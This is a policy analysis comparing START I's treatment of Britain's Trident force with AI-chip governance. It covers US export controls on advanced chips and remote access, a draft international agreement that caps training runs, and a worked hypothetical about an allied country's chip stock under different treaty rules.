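In November 2026 the *Telegraph* reported that Russia also wanted Britain to stop protecting the rest of Europe with its deterrent as a condition for peace in Ukraine, according to *Russia demands Britain stop shielding the rest of Europe* (Mukhina, 2026). European officials answered that their security was not Russia's to decide. Accepting the demand would undo Thatcher's 1980 promise to use Trident to defend the Western alliance.

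Blinova (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, reported for Sputnik that Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks at a summit in Shenzhen in November. According to Aleshin, Trump said there that the United States, Russia and China had a special responsibility for reducing nuclear arms and could agree on it among themselves. Britain and France would be third States under a treaty among those three countries, as they were under New START.

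## 2022–2026: AI computing limits and chips in allied countries

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement appears to limit how much AI computing power a state may hold or use. The nearest measures in force are American export controls, which restrict other countries' access to advanced chips but do not limit the United States' own computing power. Proposals for such an agreement include a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published in November 2025.

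The export controls are still useful evidence because American officials have had to decide how to treat chips in friendly countries. A Chinese company that cannot import an advanced chip may be able to use one in a third country's data centre, much as a state at its missile limit might arm an ally. Any comparison between these measures and START's exception for Britain is an inference, since the drafters do not make one.

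### The American rule of January 2025

The United States has expanded its controls on advanced chips since October 2022, mainly to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the broadest of these measures, the AI diffusion rule, in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), a week before President Biden left office. The rule covered chips and the weights of certain closed AI models (the numbers that make up a trained model). A country with a copy of the weights can run a model it did not train, so the rule addressed help that involves no hardware, which START I's transfer ban did not cover.

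The rule sorted countries into tiers. A small first tier contained close allies, the last contained countries under American arms embargoes, including China, and most of the world was in between. The main mechanism, according to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was an absolute cap on the number of AI chips that companies could deploy in each country. A company from a first-tier country that met high standards of security and trust could apply for approved status, which would let it place up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

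A company with a million identical chips could therefore have placed 70,000 of them in one such country. If its total had fallen to half a million, its allowance there would have fallen to 35,000. START did not tie the size of the British force to the treaty's limits in this way.

The two systems also identified allies differently. The United States listed the countries in the first tier, whether or not they had bought many American chips before. START I named no country and exempted existing cooperation. A list is easier to apply, but in a treaty the other side would have to agree to every name on it.

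Companies would have had to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). Industry and American partners and allies had protested, according to the same firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States could drop the rule without asking anyone, but if it had promised China the same limits in a treaty, it would have had to renegotiate or withdraw.

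The decision left some confusion about which older restrictions still applied. Quartz (2026) reported on whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had bought advanced Nvidia processors through their subsidiaries there without the required licences. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance that the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China predated the diffusion rule and still applied wherever the chips were going. It added that bona fide data-centre operators who were otherwise following the export rules did not have to stop their existing activities.

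### Renting a chip instead of importing it

These controls applied to shipping or transferring a chip but not to using one remotely from another country, because an American legal opinion from January 2009 held that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export rules. The government reaffirmed that opinion in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Wiley Rein. American export controls therefore did not stop a data centre in a third country from renting chips to a Chinese company that could not have imported them.

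A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) gives the government's aim as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule requires a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if the sender knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials will decide applications case by case, and the rule does not ban renting as such.

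The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip often used for comparison, scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 758 H100s. Data centres that share resources and balance their workloads as one system count together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's work between them.

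The rule also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold a year after buying its chips, the operator or another party making the transfer needs a licence then. Operators who were already providing such services have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one, or they "face future export restrictions" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Existing arrangements therefore get a grace period, whereas Britain had a lasting exemption under START I. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements contestable, so the status of those arrangements may not be settled.

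The most useful feature of the American rule for a treaty drafter is that it depends on who uses the computing power. START's transfer ban depended on who owned a missile, and its basing ban on where the missile was. Under the American rule, a chip in Malaysia that belongs to a Malaysian company can still require a licence because of a customer in Shanghai. This is the right test for remote use, but identifying a user is harder than locating a missile. A customer can work through an intermediary, so the rule requires data centres, foundries and exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

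Another part of the rule is less suitable for a treaty. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk of diversion, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States if the sender meets reporting requirements. The exemption makes sense for keeping chips away from China, but if a treaty capped American computing power, the other side would first want to count the chips that American companies owned abroad.

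The United States can also enforce the rule in ways that few other countries could. It controls the technology in the chips, and it has threatened import restrictions and tighter licensing against countries that tolerate evasion. A state worried about American chips in Japan cannot withhold a licence from a Japanese data centre, so it would need the treaty to provide the information that the United States gets by controlling the supply.

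### A draft treaty that tries to leave no third States

In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

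Their draft limits the size of each training run, not the number of chips a country may have. The parties would ban runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need their approval and monitoring. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The draft also allows limits on how many chips the world produces each year, which is the closest it comes to a cap on chips.

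These figures differ greatly from the American export threshold. On the draft's assumptions about efficiency, 1,000 H100s would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days, and 758 would take a little over two weeks. A Chinese company could therefore rent just under the amount that requires an American licence and complete a run of the size the draft would ban. The two measures have different purposes, but the comparison shows how much computing a threshold for "significant" use can allow.

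The draft has detailed rules on transfers:

| What moves | Between parties | To a country outside the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 14 days' notice and approval, which is the default | Denied by default |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs consensus of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China | Denied by default |
| Other advanced chips and equipment for making them | Not restricted by the transfer article | Only with authorisation and tracking |
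| Remote use of chips located in a party | Permitted, with monitoring of the chips | Permitted, with monitoring of the chips |

A technical body would approve chip transfers, but each member of the Executive Council could veto its decisions. China could block an American sale of chips to Britain even if both countries had joined and the sale was approved by default. The Soviet Union never had a veto over Trident sales to Britain, and in 1990 Washington refused even to limit its sales to Britain to one type of weapon. It would probably find a Chinese veto over sales to allies very hard to accept.

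Scher and colleagues propose pressuring countries that stay outside their agreement, with no exemption. Article I allows only parties to operate potentially dangerous AI chips. If a country outside the agreement were developing superintelligence, the coalition would start with export controls and sanctions, and could go as far as cyberattacks or military strikes on the country's AI hardware. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could bring nearly every other country into the agreement.

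Taiwan is a partial exception because it makes most of the world's AI chips but its status would complicate membership. The draft's commentary suggests an arrangement like the one for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency although it is not a party to the NPT. An ally unwilling to join a chip treaty between two larger powers could use a similar arrangement.

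Chips hosted abroad are the responsibility of the country where they are located. If an American company had a data centre in Britain and both countries had joined, Britain would have to declare it, though the company could still own it. If Britain had not joined, neither country's declaration would cover the chips, and the remedy under the draft would again be to bring Britain in or cut it off.

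None of the draft's fifteen articles exempts existing contracts or patterns of cooperation. Parties would have 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared facilities and register them. The closest the draft comes to exempting what already exists is its treatment of trained models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit by mid-2025, and many were freely available for download, so the draft does not try to stop people from using them. However, it limits further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP. Unlike START I's exception for Britain, this one specifies what it covers and how far it can grow.

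The draft is also stricter than START I about technical help. Parties may not assist prohibited AI research in other countries by funding it, teaching it, hosting it or providing chips for it. This ban is broader than the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's rule on blueprints. The commentary gives the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third.

Scher and colleagues often cite START I as a precedent for numerical limits, declarations of weapon locations, inspections and sharing missile test data. For their transfer rules, they use other models, including the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and Western Cold War export controls. This fits their aim, because the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention are meant to keep dangerous items from spreading to anyone, while START's transfer ban protected a balance between two states. A compute cap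 between two rivals would be closer to START, and its drafters would have to decide how to treat allies.

### How chips differ from missiles

Britain bought 58 Trident missiles over several years, while a single large data centre can hold more than 100,000 AI chips. Counting errors are also much larger for chips. A few unreported test launches were enough to make a count of British missiles wrong, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025, a range of 900,000 chips.

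Chips also vary more than missiles of one type do, so a treaty would need a common unit. The draft uses H100-equivalents, based on how fast a chip performs operations, much as START I used attributed warheads. But a fixed limit on chips, unlike one on missiles, would become looser as software improved. Historically, the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for two years, a million chips could do what had taken nine million. The ratio between two capped states would not change if both had the new methods, but an ally's small allowance could become dangerous in its own right.

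Governments owned the weapons that START limited, but companies own most AI chips. Two governments agreeing to limit chips would therefore have to pass laws that bound their companies, as the United States did when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, rather than just count their own inventories. Ownership is also less informative than it was for Trident. An American company might own chips in a Norwegian data centre and rent them to a Korean customer, and a drafter would have to decide whether those chips counted against the cap of the owner's country, the host's or the user's.

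Resale makes this worse because chips pass through distributors, server makers, repair shops and sometimes smugglers, whereas British missiles changed hands at a single American base. The draft requires notice before a transfer and treats broken or surplus chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction. START I had a similar rule for retired missiles.

According to Scher and colleagues, a chip typically lasts only a few years, so an ally needs a steady supply of replacements. This makes a limit easier to enforce in one way, because the supplier can withhold replacements without having to take any chips back.

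The comparison with missiles mostly fails when chips are used remotely. A Trident missile on a British submarine added to American strength only if Britain decided to fire it. An American company can use an ally's chips in the morning, and a local hospital can use them in the afternoon. A model trained on those chips can be in the United States within hours, while the chips stay where they are. START's transfer ban would not apply because no chip has gone to the ally, and its basing ban would not apply if the ally owned the hardware.

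The rental could be short, because on the draft's assumptions 10,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in little more than a day. The draft requires a declaration of chip numbers every 90 days, but that would not reveal such a run. The draft therefore also provides for continuous monitoring of what declared chips are doing, through inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work to check that the results match. This monitoring is possible only where the host country allows it.

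A state can rely on rented chips only to a limited extent, because its ally could cut off access in a crisis or seize the hardware. Scher and colleagues mention placing important AI infrastructure in third countries so that it could be confiscated if a party left the agreement. With the methods of 2025, training also needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Renting a whole data centre in an allied country is therefore more practical than joining its chips to a cluster at home for a single training run. Distance would matter less for running finished models.

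Chips are easier for an outsider to count when many are in one place. A cluster of 100,000 H100s draws 70 megawatts for the chips alone, at 700 watts each, and needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. A rival could therefore make a fair estimate of an ally's large data centres without permission. But satellite images don't show who a data centre's customers are, whereas anyone who saw a launch tube on a British submarine knew whose it was.

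Production is easier to monitor because so few companies are involved. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, has about 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced processors, and only two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Counting chips as they leave the factory could give a treaty something like the single American stock from which Britain drew its missiles. China's supply chain is growing, so this advantage may not last.

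### An ally with a million chips

This example is hypothetical, and the conclusions drawn from it are inferences. States A and B have each agreed by treaty to a cap of 10 million chips of equal power, and both are at the cap. Country C is A's ally and has not joined the treaty. It holds a million chips, bought from A's companies under contracts that predate the treaty. If chips last four years and C's are evenly spread in age, C needs 250,000 replacements a year.

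If A and C would work together against B, they have 11 million chips to B's 10 million, a ratio of 1.1. Russia makes the same calculation about British and French warheads.

A flat ban on transfers would have no immediate effect. C would keep its million chips, and A's companies could keep renting them. But without replacements, C would have 500,000 chips after two years and none after four, unless it found another supplier. The ban would bring the ratio down to 1.0 by making an ally that had agreed to nothing give up its AI industry. A's companies would have to break their contracts, and C would have a strong reason to buy from a country outside the treaty or build its own chip factories. The protests against the diffusion rule, which was milder, suggest that A's government would have trouble maintaining such a ban.

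Now suppose the treaty exempts existing patterns of chip supply without limiting the quantity supplied, as START I did for strategic arms. C keeps buying and increases its stock by half each year, reaching about 5 million chips after four years. B now faces a combined 15 million chips in A and C. If A's companies rent 4 million of C's, A is using 14 million despite a cap of 10 million, without breaking any rule. Much of C's growth might be for ordinary business, but B couldn't tell. B could complain or leave the treaty.

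A cut-off at signature, like START's, would also be riskier for chips than it was for missiles, because A's companies could sign large contracts with C in the last months of the negotiations. The drafters could prevent this by using C's stock on a date before the talks began, but they would need a figure for that stock.

Under a narrower exception, A could supply C as long as C's stock of A's chips stayed at or below a million. A would report the quantity, serial numbers, date and place of each shipment, and show that C had destroyed the chips being replaced. B could use these reports to check that about 250,000 chips were shipped and 250,000 destroyed each year. The ratio would stay at 1.1. C could still buy chips elsewhere, because A can limit only its own sales.

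The ceiling would not limit remote use, since A could rent all of C's million chips and use 11 million in total. The treaty would need to count chips in C that serve A's customers towards A's cap. If A's companies rented 400,000 of them, A could keep only 9.6 million at home, and B would face 10.6 million in A and C combined. The same rule would apply to B if its companies rented from C.

Somebody would have to check who C's customers were, but C has not signed the treaty. A could make audits a condition of sale, as the American rule of November 2026 attaches conditions to chips that are already abroad. C could also consent directly, as five NATO allies consented to Soviet inspections under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. C might well refuse, because customer records contain commercial and perhaps military secrets. It might also object to having its stock of chips written into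 a treaty between other countries, as Britain objected to much looser limits on Trident.

Then A and B agree to halve their caps to 5 million chips. The table shows how many chips A and C have together for each chip B has. The third row assumes that C has grown to 5 million chips, and the fifth assumes that A's companies rent 400,000 of C's chips.

| Rule for the ally | Caps of 10 million | Caps of 5 million |
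|---|---|---|
| Flat ban, at first | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Flat ban, after four years without another supplier | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Open-ended exception | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Fixed ceiling of a million | 1.10 | 1.20 |
| Fixed ceiling, with rented chips counted | 1.06 | 1.12 |
| Ceiling of one tenth of the cap | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The open-ended exception gives the worst result, and the table understates the problem. To meet its new cap, A has to get rid of 5 million working chips. If it sold them all to C, which started with 1 million, C would have 6 million and the two allies would still have 11 million in total. B would have cut its stock by half while A's side cut nothing. A treaty with any exception for allies would therefore need a separate rule for surplus chips.

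Under a fixed ceiling, C's stock stays constant while its share of the cap doubles from 10 to 20 per cent. A ceiling set as a share of the cap, like the percentage in the diffusion rule, avoids this by requiring C to reduce its stock to 500,000 chips. A could force this reduction by withholding replacements for two years. But C would lose half its chips because of a bargain between two other countries, which would give it a strong reason to look for a supplier that had not signed.
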